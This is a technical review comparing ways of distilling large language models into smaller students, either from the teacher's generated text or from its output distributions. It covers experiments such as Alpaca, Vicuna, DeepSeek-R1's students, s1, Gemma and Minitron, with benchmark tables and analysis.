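The adversarial method beat text-only training by about 1.5 points for the Qwen students and about half a point for the Llama students. The scale compresses differences. If GPT-4o rated its own answer 8, a score of 50.6 would mean a rating of about 8.2 for the student, and 52.1 would mean about 8.7. On three sets of prompts that differed from the training data, text-only training sometimes made the student worse. On one of them, Dolly, the 14B student scored 49.1 before distillation, 48.2 after text-only training and 50.4 after the adversarial method.

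The main reason for caution is that the scores are GPT-4o's ratings, which evidently separate strong models poorly and measure how much GPT-4o favours an answer rather than how closely it resembles the teacher's. The 14B student scored above its teacher on all four sets of prompts, even though it was trained to imitate that teacher. Before any training it was already within 1.7 points of GPT-5-Chat on the main test, and GPT-5-Chat fell slightly short of parity with GPT-4o on the other three.

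Length may account for part of the gain. GPT-4o's instructions listed "level of detail" among the qualities to rate. On the main test, the 14B student's answers averaged 439 tokens after adversarial training, compared with 319 after text-only training and 329 for the teacher. On Dolly, the adversarially trained student averaged 263 tokens and the teacher 149. The text-only student's answers were much closer to the teacher's in length and shared more short word sequences with them, even though GPT-4o rated them lower.

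Ye and colleagues also had human judges compare the answers of three of the students. On the main test, the judges preferred the adversarial student to both the untrained and the text-only student in more than half of the comparisons, and preferred the other student in fewer than 30%, with few exceptions. This is better evidence that the answers improved, though human judges, too, may favor longer answers.

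The text-only baseline might also be weaker than it needed to be. Ye and colleagues searched learning rates between 1e-6 and 5e-6, and the highest rate worked best for text-only training in every experiment, so a still higher one might have done better.

The method is also sensitive to how the discriminator is trained. When the discriminator was trained once and then frozen, the student learned within about 300 steps to write answers of up to 1,300 tokens that scored well without resembling the teacher's. Without the discriminator's warm-up, the 7B student scored 49.0, slightly below text-only training. A discriminator larger than the student didn't help. Distilling GPT-5-Chat into the 14B student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs.

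### A single snapshot of the student's answers

*SODA* removes the discriminator. Before any training, the student answers each prompt once, and the trainer pairs that answer with the teacher's. After a short warm-up on the teacher's text, the student trains by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that raises the probability of the preferred answer in a pair relative to the rejected one. The teacher's answer y⁺ always counts as preferred and the student's original answer y⁻ as rejected:

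L = −ln σ(β ln[p(y⁺)/w(y⁺)] − β ln[p(y⁻)/w(y⁻)])

Here p is the student's current probability, w is its probability after the warm-up, and β controls how far training may move p from w. The method is "semi on-policy" because the student generated the text itself, but before training.

On the main test, *SODA* reports 49.2 and 51.5 for the 3B and 7B Qwen students and 49.1 and 51.8 for the two Llama students, each between 0.3 and 1.5 points above the adversarial method. Its students matched or beat the adversarial method's in 15 of 16 comparisons across the four sets of prompts, with an average gain of 0.9 points. Training the 7B Qwen student took about 4 hours on eight H100 GPUs, compared with about 40 hours for the adversarial method. The adversarial method's scores come from Ye and colleagues' paper, not from a new run. The two papers used the same prompts, teacher and judging procedure,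 but differences of a point between separate experiments are weak evidence that one method is better.

The most informative experiment in *SODA* varies the source of the rejected answers. When another student's answers replaced the student's own, scores on the main test fell from 49.2 to 48.0 for the 3B Qwen model and from 49.1 to 48.2 for the 3B Llama model. Deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o-mini lowered them further, to 47.7 and 46.9. So the student's own answers do help a little, as expected from exposure bias.

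But replacing the rejected answers with new ones from the partly trained student lowered the scores, to 48.5 and 48.1 when done at step 100 and to 47.8 and 47.4 at step 200. *SODA* attributes the drop to the student having improved by then, so that its answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's. A teacher that scores text doesn't have this problem, because it can give high scores to most of an answer and correct a few tokens, while DPO rejects the whole answer.

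The formula suggests another reason. With unlimited pairs, the student that minimises the loss has probabilities proportional to

w(y) × [q(y)/p₀(y)]^(1/β)

where p₀ is the student before training. If there were no warm-up and β were 1, w would equal p₀ and the result would be exactly the teacher's distribution q. After a warm-up, the student overshoots. In the weather example, a warm-up that takes the student halfway to the teacher, followed by DPO with β at 1, ends with 0.67 for *sunny*, 0.27 for *cloudy*, 0.05 for *windy* and 0.01 for *frosty*. *Cloudy* started at 0.10 and passes the teacher's 0.20, and *windy* falls below the teacher's 0.08. A smaller β exaggerates the difference further. The student is moving away from its old self as well as towards the teacher, and if GPT-4o rates GPT-5-Chat's habits highly, an exaggerated version of them could score above GPT-5-Chat. That would explain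 why the larger Llama student beat the teacher on all four sets of prompts, although neither paper tests it.

*SODA* also notes a limitation of its method, which assumes that the teacher's answer is better than the student's. That assumption is safe for students of 3B to 8B parameters but less so for students of 72B or more. Anyone copying a frontier model would probably want a student at least that large.

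*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) supports the general idea with a different judge. The researchers trained a 3B Qwen student on 4,000 answers that GPT-5.1 wrote for adult or child readers. The judge is a discriminator, a simple statistical model that uses eight features of each answer, including its length, its topics and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained student's answers with the original student's, and the win rates below exclude ties.

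| Training | Win rate against the original student (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Text only | 79.0% (75.7–81.9) |
| Text, then DPO | 82.0% (78.9–84.7) |
| Text, then reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 85.8% (83.0–88.2) |
| Text, then reinforcement learning on the ratings alone | 73.8% (70.4–77.0) |

The discriminator improved on text-only training by more than sampling error would explain. The outside ratings alone can't account for the gain, because training only on them produced a worse student than text-only training did. The DPO row uses a recipe close to *SODA*'s, and its advantage over text-only training is so small that the intervals overlap. Without the initial training on text, DPO reached only 46.9%, no better than the original student. With 500 answers instead of 4,000, the discriminator raised the win rate from 57.9% to 65.5%.

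### How text-only methods compare with a teacher that scores

Ye and colleagues, *SODA*, and Wiliński and colleagues all compare their methods with text-only training, but none includes a student whose own answers were scored with the same teacher's probabilities. Wang and colleagues include such a student but don't use a discriminator. The two sets of results can't be combined because one measures accuracy on exams and coding problems and the other measures a model's ratings of chat answers. The experiments also use different teachers and, in some cases, much larger students.

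In one experiment, Ye and colleagues replaced GPT-5-Chat with Qwen2.5 14B, an open teacher whose probabilities anyone can compute. They distilled it into the two Llama students, and the adversarial method beat text-only training by 0.6 points on the main test for each student. They did not test distillation from probabilities because Llama and Qwen split text into different tokens. But the 3B and 7B Qwen students from their main experiment use the same tokens as this teacher, so on-policy distillation with full distributions would have worked on them without any conversion.

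## Released models trained on generated text alone

Several well-known open models were trained only on text from a stronger model. Some were larger and trained on far more data than the students in the controlled comparisons, so they show how well a student can do with text alone. But nobody trained a second copy of any of these students on the teacher's distributions, so their scores can't show how much the distributions would have added.

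### Alpaca and Vicuna

In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford introduced *Alpaca*, an instruction-following model built on an academic budget. They prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with 175 human-written instructions and answers to generate 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on these examples in three hours for less than $100.

Five of Alpaca's developers compared its answers with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, its true win rate could be between about 43% and 58%. The test instructions covered everyday tasks, such as writing emails and social media posts. Alpaca also made up facts more readily than its teacher. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although Dodoma replaced it in 1974.

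Two weeks later, LMSYS took the same approach with *Vicuna* (2023), training it on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training the 13B model cost around $300. The developers didn't need to query ChatGPT for this data, so restrictions on its API would not have affected them.

LMSYS claimed that Vicuna had more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. GPT-4 scored both models' answers to 80 questions on a 10-point scale, and Vicuna's total was 638 to ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with the base LLaMA 13B on the same test, LLaMA scored 74% of Vicuna's total, so 92% is less impressive than it sounds. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noticed that GPT-4 was poor at judging maths and coding.

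### The false promise study

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether models like these had caught up with ChatGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-2 1.5B, LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. The main dataset, meant to cover the full range of what people ask a chatbot, combined about 50,000 ShareGPT dialogues, 27,000 answers from a published collection and 10,000 exchanges from Discord servers. A second dataset covered only factual question answering, with 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark.

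About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. The prompts included no coding tasks because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably. The workers rated roughly 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

On the MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions benchmarks, however, the models trained on the broad dataset scored no higher than their base models, and sometimes lower, regardless of how much data they were trained on.

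| Model | Training data | Natural Questions accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | none | 17 |
| LLaMA 7B | broad | 10 |
| LLaMA 7B | narrow | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | none | 20 |
| LLaMA 13B | broad | 15 |
| LLaMA 13B | narrow | 27 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 |

Gudibande and colleagues explain the disagreement between raters and benchmarks by separating style from content. They compared how closely the imitators' answers resembled ChatGPT's with how closely two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt resembled each other. The similarity between ChatGPT's own answers is a sensible ceiling, because those answers vary.

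| Measure | LLaMA, untrained | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

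On these measures, the student had learned nearly everything it could. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, an imitation model copied the structure of ChatGPT's answer, from the opening overview to the closing summary, but got the content wrong. The imitation models also learned ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text.

### Would log-probabilities have helped?

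Gudibande and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT's probabilities, so soft targets might have changed their result, though their data makes this unlikely.

Soft targets and extra text both reduce sampling noise. Using 500 times as much text didn't raise the benchmark scores, so noise probably wasn't the main obstacle. In the maths experiment by Li and colleagues, adding a teacher's probabilities helped at least as much as doubling the text. Soft targets could well help more than that on other data, but they seem unlikely to raise scores where a 500-fold increase in text didn't.

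Limited coverage is a better explanation than missing logits for why these students learn a teacher's style more readily than its facts. A student can learn the capital of Tanzania from a transcript only if somebody asked about it. If somebody did, a confident teacher's text already contains the answer, Dodoma, and otherwise the teacher's distributions on that transcript don't include it either. Style appears in every answer, so a student sees thousands of examples and the noise averages out quickly.

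Results from the narrow dataset support this. With text alone, 6,000 short examples closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT on Natural Questions for the 7B model and nearly two-thirds for the 13B model. The examples can't have contained the answers to most of the test questions, so they probably taught the students to use facts they already had and answer in the few words that the benchmark accepts. The broad dataset may have lowered scores because its conversational style conflicts with the benchmarks, as Gudibande and colleagues suspect.

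Accuracy also improved steadily with a larger base model, but not with more imitation data. The study concluded that a student gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use them. If so, imitation would work better with a stronger student or with a large amount of data aimed at particular skills, and DeepSeek's 2025 experiment had both.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

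In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers, along with six smaller models trained on text R1 generated. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained the smaller models by ordinary fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning afterwards, although it expected that adding reinforcement learning could have improved them substantially.

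The training set had 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion tokens. That is 29 times as many as in the largest dataset that Gudibande and colleagues used. DeepSeek had R1's weights and could have computed its full distributions, but it chose to use text alone. One reason may have been that the students were Qwen and Llama models, which split text into different tokens than R1 does.

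The scores below are percentages from DeepSeek's report. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 competition maths problems, MATH-500 has easier ones, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming contest problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
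| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Even the 1.5B student beat GPT-4o on both maths tests, but it scored far lower on science questions and programming.

The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't show how much the students gained, because that depends on where they started. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the standard chat version of the 32B student's starting model, scored 26.7 on AIME 2024, 84.0 on MATH-500 and 49.0 on GPQA Diamond. If these scores are a fair stand-in for the starting point, training on text alone closed 86% of the gap to R1 on AIME, 77% on MATH-500 and 58% on GPQA.

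These scores vary widely between runs. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) ran the 32B student on the same 30 AIME problems more than two dozen times, and its score ranged from 60% to 80%, with an average of about 71%. That range is wide enough to account for the difference between the 32B and 70B students, but not for the gain of about 45 points over the starting model.

The same runs averaged about 57% on AIME 2025. R1 solved about 75% of one of that year's two AIME papers, so the student seems to have fallen further behind on newer problems. The 2024 problems were public before Qwen2.5 came out, so some of the student's success on them may come from having seen them in pretraining.

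The results from R1's students are largely compatible with the false promise study by Gudibande and colleagues. Maths and code made up about 92% of the tokens in the students' training data and are most of what the benchmarks test. In the study's terms, this was narrow imitation on a very large scale.

### What a long trace contains

R1's maths samples averaged 6,094 tokens, while the answer to an AIME problem is a whole number below 1,000. A student trained on the full samples therefore gets about 2,000 times as many target tokens per problem as one trained only on the answers, which would get about three.

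The intermediate steps also make each prediction easier. A student trained to answer 17 × 24 with only 408 must do the whole calculation before it writes the first digit. The teacher's full distribution hardly helps, because a teacher that can multiply puts nearly all its probability on 408. A trace might contain 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, each a step that a small model can learn. So the text of a trace can teach a student more than full distributions over a bare answer.

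Much of a trace also consists of near-certain tokens, such as copied expressions and the results of simple sums, where soft targets add little. In an invented trace of 6,000 tokens, the teacher might give its top choice a probability of 0.999 at 5,400 positions and split its probability 0.6 to 0.4 between two tokens at the other 600. By the measure of noise used for the weather example (one minus the sum of the squared probabilities), the near-certain tokens add about 11 in total and the uncertain ones add 288. Soft targets would therefore remove much noise from only about one token in ten.

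Reasoning traces may also reduce exposure bias. Unlike polished answers, they include mistakes followed by corrections, so the student trains on some of the prefixes it will reach when it makes mistakes of its own.

Longer traces don't in themselves favour text over soft targets, because a soft-target student would also get 6,000 distributions from a 6,000-token trace. Longer answers also leave more room for errors. If a student makes a serious error once in 10,000 tokens, it has about a 3% chance of making one in a 300-token answer and a 45% chance in a 6,000-token trace. A teacher that scores the student's own writing could therefore be more valuable for long traces than for short answers. DeepSeek's results show that text-only students can do well on long problems, but they don't show that longer answers no longer carry a higher risk of error.

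All of this depends on the provider showing the trace, and some providers hide or summarise it.

### From a thousand traces to a million

Muennighoff and colleagues wanted to know how little data would be enough. They used the API of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to collect traces and answers for about 59,000 questions. They then dropped every question that a 7B or 32B Qwen model could already solve, and picked 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The resulting model, s1, was trained much as an imitator would train one, using only text from a closed teacher and a student from another company.

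The table compares s1 with other 32B students. "Forced" means that when the model was about to stop thinking, the researchers added the word "Wait" to its trace to make it continue.

| Model | Training traces | Teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0 | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
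| s1, forced | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3 | 93.0 | 58.1 |
| R1's 32B student | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |

On AIME, s1 solved 15 problems without budget forcing, compared with eight for the model it started from and 18 for its teacher, Gemini. Scores on this test vary enough between runs that the gap between s1 and Gemini could easily be noise, but the gain of seven problems over the starting model probably isn't.

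Training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial improvement over the chosen 1,000, but choosing 1,000 at random, or by length or diversity alone, lowered the AIME score by around 30%. *LIMO* (2025) used only 817 examples and reported 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH.

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), a much larger project, found that more training data does help, at least for a smaller student. The project ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a dataset of traces, each time fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples. It then scaled the best recipe up to 1.2 million examples to train OpenThinker3-7B. The comparison below uses one test setup for all three models.

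| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | R1's 7B student | OpenThinker3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 51.3 | 69.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 38.0 | 53.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (June 2024 to January 2025) | 16.3 | 34.5 | 51.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 33.2 | 53.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 12.7 | 12.4 | 10.2 |
| Average over 12 benchmarks | 24.0 | 42.9 | 55.3 |

R1's 7B student started from a maths version of Qwen2.5, so OpenThinker3 is the only student whose exact starting model is included in the table. Scores also depend heavily on the test setup. DeepSeek reported 49.1 on GPQA for the same student that scored 33.2 here.

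Training on text alone more than doubled the 7B model's average score, and OpenThinker3 also beat two models of similar size that had used reinforcement learning, AceReason (52.9) and Skywork-OR1 (51.6). But neither student improved on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. All three scores on that exam are low enough that guessing may explain most of them, but the lack of improvement fits the older finding that imitation does little for knowledge the student lacks.

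Guha and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, which let them make a dataset at least 16 times larger, and the extra data significantly improved the students. An imitator can do this through any API, even one that doesn't return log-probabilities. Repeated answers show more of the teacher's distribution over whole solutions than a single transcript does, although they also give the student new text to learn from.

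A stronger model is not always a better teacher. QwQ-32B scored lower than R1 on the benchmarks but produced better students. Patiño and colleagues similarly found that a 235B teacher did no better than a 30B one.

#### Keeping only the correct answers

DeepSeek sampled several responses to each prompt and kept only the correct ones. In principle, this filtering gives text an advantage over the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the teacher chooses a good approach to a problem 20% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time, and the good approach succeeds 90% of the time and the bad one 10%. After the wrong answers are removed, 69% of the remaining traces use the good approach. A soft target at the point where the teacher chooses an approach would still train the student to choose the good one only 20% of the time.

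In practice, checking and filtering answers seems to help little. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of doing it, and none gave a significant improvement. Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept wrong answers in the training data for s1, and their grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces correct. Much of what s1 learned from Gemini therefore didn't depend on the answers being right.

### What the student already knew

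Muennighoff and colleagues' student must have got most of its mathematical knowledge from pretraining, because a thousand traces are too few to teach a model mathematics. The central claim of *LIMO* is that a few hundred good examples are enough to draw out knowledge a model already has. If this is right, a high score after distillation is weaker evidence of what the teacher passed on than it seems.

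*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) tested what students learn from reasoning traces by damaging the traces. Students trained on traces with wrong final answers were only 3.2% less accurate than students trained on correct ones, and removing typical reasoning words also made little difference. Shuffling or deleting steps did much more harm. The paper concludes that students learn the structure of long reasoning and not the content of each step. However, a trace with a wrong answer may still contain mostly correct steps, so the test doesn't show that the content doesn't matter.

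DeepSeek's reinforcement learning experiment is a more direct test because it used no teacher model. The company trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base for more than 10,000 steps, rewarding correct answers to maths, coding and science problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32B, R1's text alone | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

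If Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is again the starting point, the model could gain 20 of the 46 AIME points without any traces from R1. The other 26 are a rough estimate of what R1's text contributed, though a longer or better reinforcement learning run might have gained some of them too.

Qwen2.5's pretraining data might already have contained reasoning traces from other models, so DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, before the first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. A 7B model can therefore learn some reasoning without a teacher, but R1's 7B student scored 55.5%, and the student's better starting model probably doesn't explain all of the difference.

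Training students of different sizes on the same traces is another way to see what pretraining contributes. Bespoke Labs' 17,000 traces raised a 32B Qwen model from 26.7% to 63.3% on AIME 2024, according to scores collected by Muennighoff and colleagues. Guha and colleagues report that a 7B model trained on the same traces scored 14.3%, no better than the 15.0% it started with. The 7B model reached 29.3% with 114,000 traces and 60.7% with about a million. The test setups differed, and the questions and answers changed as the datasets grew, but the results suggest that the 32B model needed to learn how to use what it already knew, while the 7B model had to learn much of that knowledge from the teacher's text.

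Soft targets should therefore add little when a student only needs to pick up a way of working, because a small amount of text is enough for that. They could save a lot of data when a student is learning skills it doesn't have, as small students are. The controlled Qwen experiments fit this pattern, since the advantage of soft targets was largest for the 0.5B student and had disappeared by 3B.

### Text-only students in 2026

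Researchers still train students on generated text alone. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) treats it as established that fine-tuning on traces alone gives competitive smaller models, and uses the existing *OpenThoughts* and *s1* datasets with models of up to about 32B parameters. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) repeats DeepSeek's finding that small models distilled from R1 did better than those it tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. Some newer work, such as *MI-Distillation* (2026), selects traces to suit the student, because a more detailed trace may contain more information but be harder for a small model to learn from.

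The strongest scores above are from the first half of 2025, and both the students and their teachers are now old. We can't infer from these scores how close a student trained only on generated text could come to a leading model of 2026. A student would have more to learn from a newer teacher, but a newer student would start from better pretraining, so the gap could have grown or shrunk.

*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, May 2026) measured how closely students resemble their teachers rather than how capable they are. Hasan fine-tuned Qwen and Llama students on their teachers' responses to prompts from a 5,000-prompt set covering ten kinds of request, including coding, summarising and safety questions. The students' answers moved closer in meaning to their teachers'. The Qwen student's similarity score was 0.788 before distillation and 0.862 after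 it, and the Llama student's rose from 0.814 to 0.874. Hasan then showed another model two answers to the same prompt and asked it to pick the teacher's. For Qwen, the judging model was right about 66% of the time before distillation and 58% after, where guessing would give 50%.

The remaining differences were clearest in style and formatting, in technical subjects and in how the models handled slightly altered prompts. The difference in style is a little surprising, because Gudibande and colleagues found that text-only training copied style best. But the two studies measured style differently, and matching how often ChatGPT uses a list is easier than fooling a judge that can see both answers side by side.

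Hasan also tried using the query budget on prompts where the student and teacher disagreed most, but this didn't consistently beat a random sample spread evenly across prompt types. When only the teacher's text is available, broad coverage seems to be at least as good a use of queries as targeting the student's weak spots.

Companies that own the teacher model have been moving away from training students on generated text alone. Hugging Face counts the models distilled from R1 among those trained on text, but reports that most of the leading labs it reviewed in 2026 now use on-policy distillation.

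## Released models trained on a teacher's distributions

Several companies have trained open models on the full output distributions of a larger model whose weights they held. Most compared the result with ordinary training on human text, because that was their realistic alternative. An imitator's alternative is to train on text written by the teacher, and only one of the experiments below comes close to testing that comparison.

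### Gemma

Google DeepMind pre-trained the 2B and 9B models of its Gemma 2 family on soft targets. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), the loss used only these targets, never the actual next token in the text. The 9B model trained on 8 trillion tokens, with the 27B Gemma 2 model as its teacher, and the 2B model trained on 2 trillion.

Google reasoned that small models improve only slowly with more text and that a teacher's full distribution gives them more to learn from each token. It tested this in smaller runs with a 7B teacher. A 2B student trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks, compared with 60.3 for the same model trained without a teacher. A second test measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better).

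| Student size | Without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| 200M | 23 | 21 |
| 400M | 19 | 17 |
| 1B | 17 | 15 |

Measured in loss, the gain rises from 0.09 for the smallest student to 0.13 for the largest, but Google published whole numbers, so rounding alone could produce that rise. Google concluded only that the gain persists as the student grows.

Both tests hold the number of tokens fixed, but training with a teacher takes more compute. Google also credits distillation for the 2B model's 4.5-point lead over the first-generation Gemma 2B, which was trained on more text. The architecture also changed between generations, so distillation may explain only part of the lead.

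Google published no comparison with training on text written by the teacher, although a larger model wrote most of the answers in Gemma 2's fine-tuning data. Google also used on-policy distillation.

Gemma 3 also used distillation in pre-training, sampling 256 of the teacher's logits per token according to seminar slides from LMU Munich. In the experiments by Anshumann and colleagues, training on about five randomly drawn tokens matched training on the full distribution, so sampling 256 probably lost very little. In post-training, Gemma 3 learned from a large instruction-tuned teacher. Hugging Face infers that Gemma 4's post-training involved some distillation too, because the Gemma 4 report describes a similar recipe.

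### Minitron

Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) made NVIDIA's Minitron models by pruning the 15B Nemotron-4 model, as described in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*. They measured how strongly each attention head, neuron and embedding dimension responded to 1,024 text samples, cut the least important ones to make an 8B model, then pruned that to 4B. To repair the damage from pruning, they retrained each student on 94 billion tokens with the original 15B model as teacher. The loss was forward KL on the output distributions, with no hard targets. The 8B student scored 63.8 on MMLU, compared with 66.6 for its teacher and 54.7 for NVIDIA's previous 8B model, which had trained on 3.8 trillion tokens.

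The researchers tested several alternatives to this recipe. The table shows 4B models trained with ordinary hard targets or with the 15B teacher's distributions.

| Starting point | Targets | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Hard | 150 billion | 46.22 | 24.36 |
| Random weights | Hard | 400 billion | 48.23 | 26.24 |
| Pruned from 15B | Hard | 150 billion | 50.85 | 24.57 |
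| Pruned from 15B | Soft | 100 billion | 51.04 | 37.81 |
| Pruned from 8B | Soft | 100 billion | 52.04 | 42.45 |

For the two models pruned directly from 15B, soft targets added 13 points on MMLU but only 0.2 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. The 13-point gain is hard to interpret because the pruned model was still at chance on MMLU after ordinary retraining, and a score at chance doesn't show how close a model is to improving. All five models were much weaker than the released Minitron 4B, which scored 75.0 on HellaSwag and 58.6 on MMLU.

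Muralidharan and colleagues gave the hard-target models 50% more tokens to make up for the computing used to run the teacher. By their own figures, this was probably too little. A training step takes 3.7 times as much computing for the 15B model as for the 4B one. If running a model on text takes about a third as much computing as training it on that text, using the teacher multiplies the computing per token by about 2.2. Still, a pruned model that was at chance after 150 billion tokens would probably not have caught up if given the 70 billion more needed to match that computing.

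#### Adding hard targets

In a separate test on an older 8B model, forward KL alone gave a loss of 2.107 on held-out text. Adding a hard-target loss on the same text raised it to 2.117. The increase is small but notable because hard targets train the model directly on the quantity the test measures. The variance account predicts this result if the teacher's probabilities are accurate enough, since the observed next word then adds mostly noise.

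The result is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that mixtures helped their students. Their hard targets came from the teacher's text, and the benefit appeared when the students wrote their own answers, where exposure bias can arise that loss on human text can't measure.

Reverse KL did much worse than forward KL on a student with half its layers removed (2.665 compared with 2.155). However, loss on held-out text favours forward KL, because neither is averaged over the student's own output.

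#### Looking inside the teacher

Anyone with the teacher's weights can also read its hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. A student can train to match these vectors as well as the output distribution, with a learned conversion where the two models' vectors differ in size. Muralidharan and colleagues tried eleven ways of doing this on the student with half the layers. Six lowered the loss, at best from 2.155 to 2.141, and five raised it.

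Students that kept their layers gained nothing from training on the teacher's hidden states in addition to its output distributions. After 18.9 billion tokens, the 8B student scored 58.3 on MMLU with output distributions alone and 58.0 with hidden states added. Training on five times as much text raised the score to 62.8.

This suggests that an API returning complete output distributions would give an imitator nearly all the useful training signal that the weights could provide. However, the evidence comes from students pruned from their own teacher, which already have hidden states similar to the teacher's. A student built by another company might learn more from the teacher's hidden states.

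Pruned students also have the advantage of inheriting the teacher's weights, which no API offers. After 1.8 billion tokens of retraining, the best pruned 8B model had a loss of 2.049, while a model of similar size that started from random weights had a loss of 3.953. The inherited weights were much of the reason Minitron took little compute to train.

#### Short lists again

Muralidharan and colleagues also tried keeping only the teacher's most likely tokens. Keeping 100 or fewer reduced accuracy significantly, and keeping more did no better than using the full distribution. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that keeping 16 tokens preserved about four-fifths of the gain.

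The difference probably comes from how each group treated the unlisted tokens. The Minitron test discarded both models' logits for these tokens before computing the loss. If each model's probabilities for the listed tokens were then rescaled to sum to one, the loss compared only the ratios between them. With two tokens listed in the weather example, a student that gave 0.07 to *sunny*, 0.02 to *cloudy*, 0.50 to *windy* and 0.41 to *frosty* would have a loss of zero, because 0.07 to 0.02 is the same ratio as 0.70 to 0.20. Yang and colleagues pooled the remaining probability, so the same student would have a loss above zero.

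#### Other companies' models as teachers

NVIDIA next applied the method to models that it hadn't trained. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) compressed Llama 3.1 8B to 4B and Mistral NeMo 12B to 8B, again with forward KL as the only loss. NVIDIA didn't have Meta's and Mistral's private training data, and the original teachers were less accurate on its own text. It therefore fine-tuned each teacher on about 100 billion tokens of that text before or during distillation, which improved the student. A customer who can only query the teacher can't do this.

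They also plotted the loss of two 8B students during retraining, one with soft targets and one with hard targets. Soft targets did better, but the paper gives no scores for either student. NVIDIA's later *Minitron-SSM* (2025) and the Polish-language *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) use the same loss function and cite the earlier findings as the reason.

### A comparison with the teacher's own text

*Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (Ghita, Desai and Boier, 2026), an NVIDIA study, comes closest to testing the choice an imitator faces. The team had Qwen3-32B sort 500,000 synthetic financial headlines into 35 categories and recorded its reasoning and labels. They then pruned the same model to half its size and trained this student in four ways, using either the teacher's text or its distributions, and covering either the labels alone or both the reasoning and the labels.

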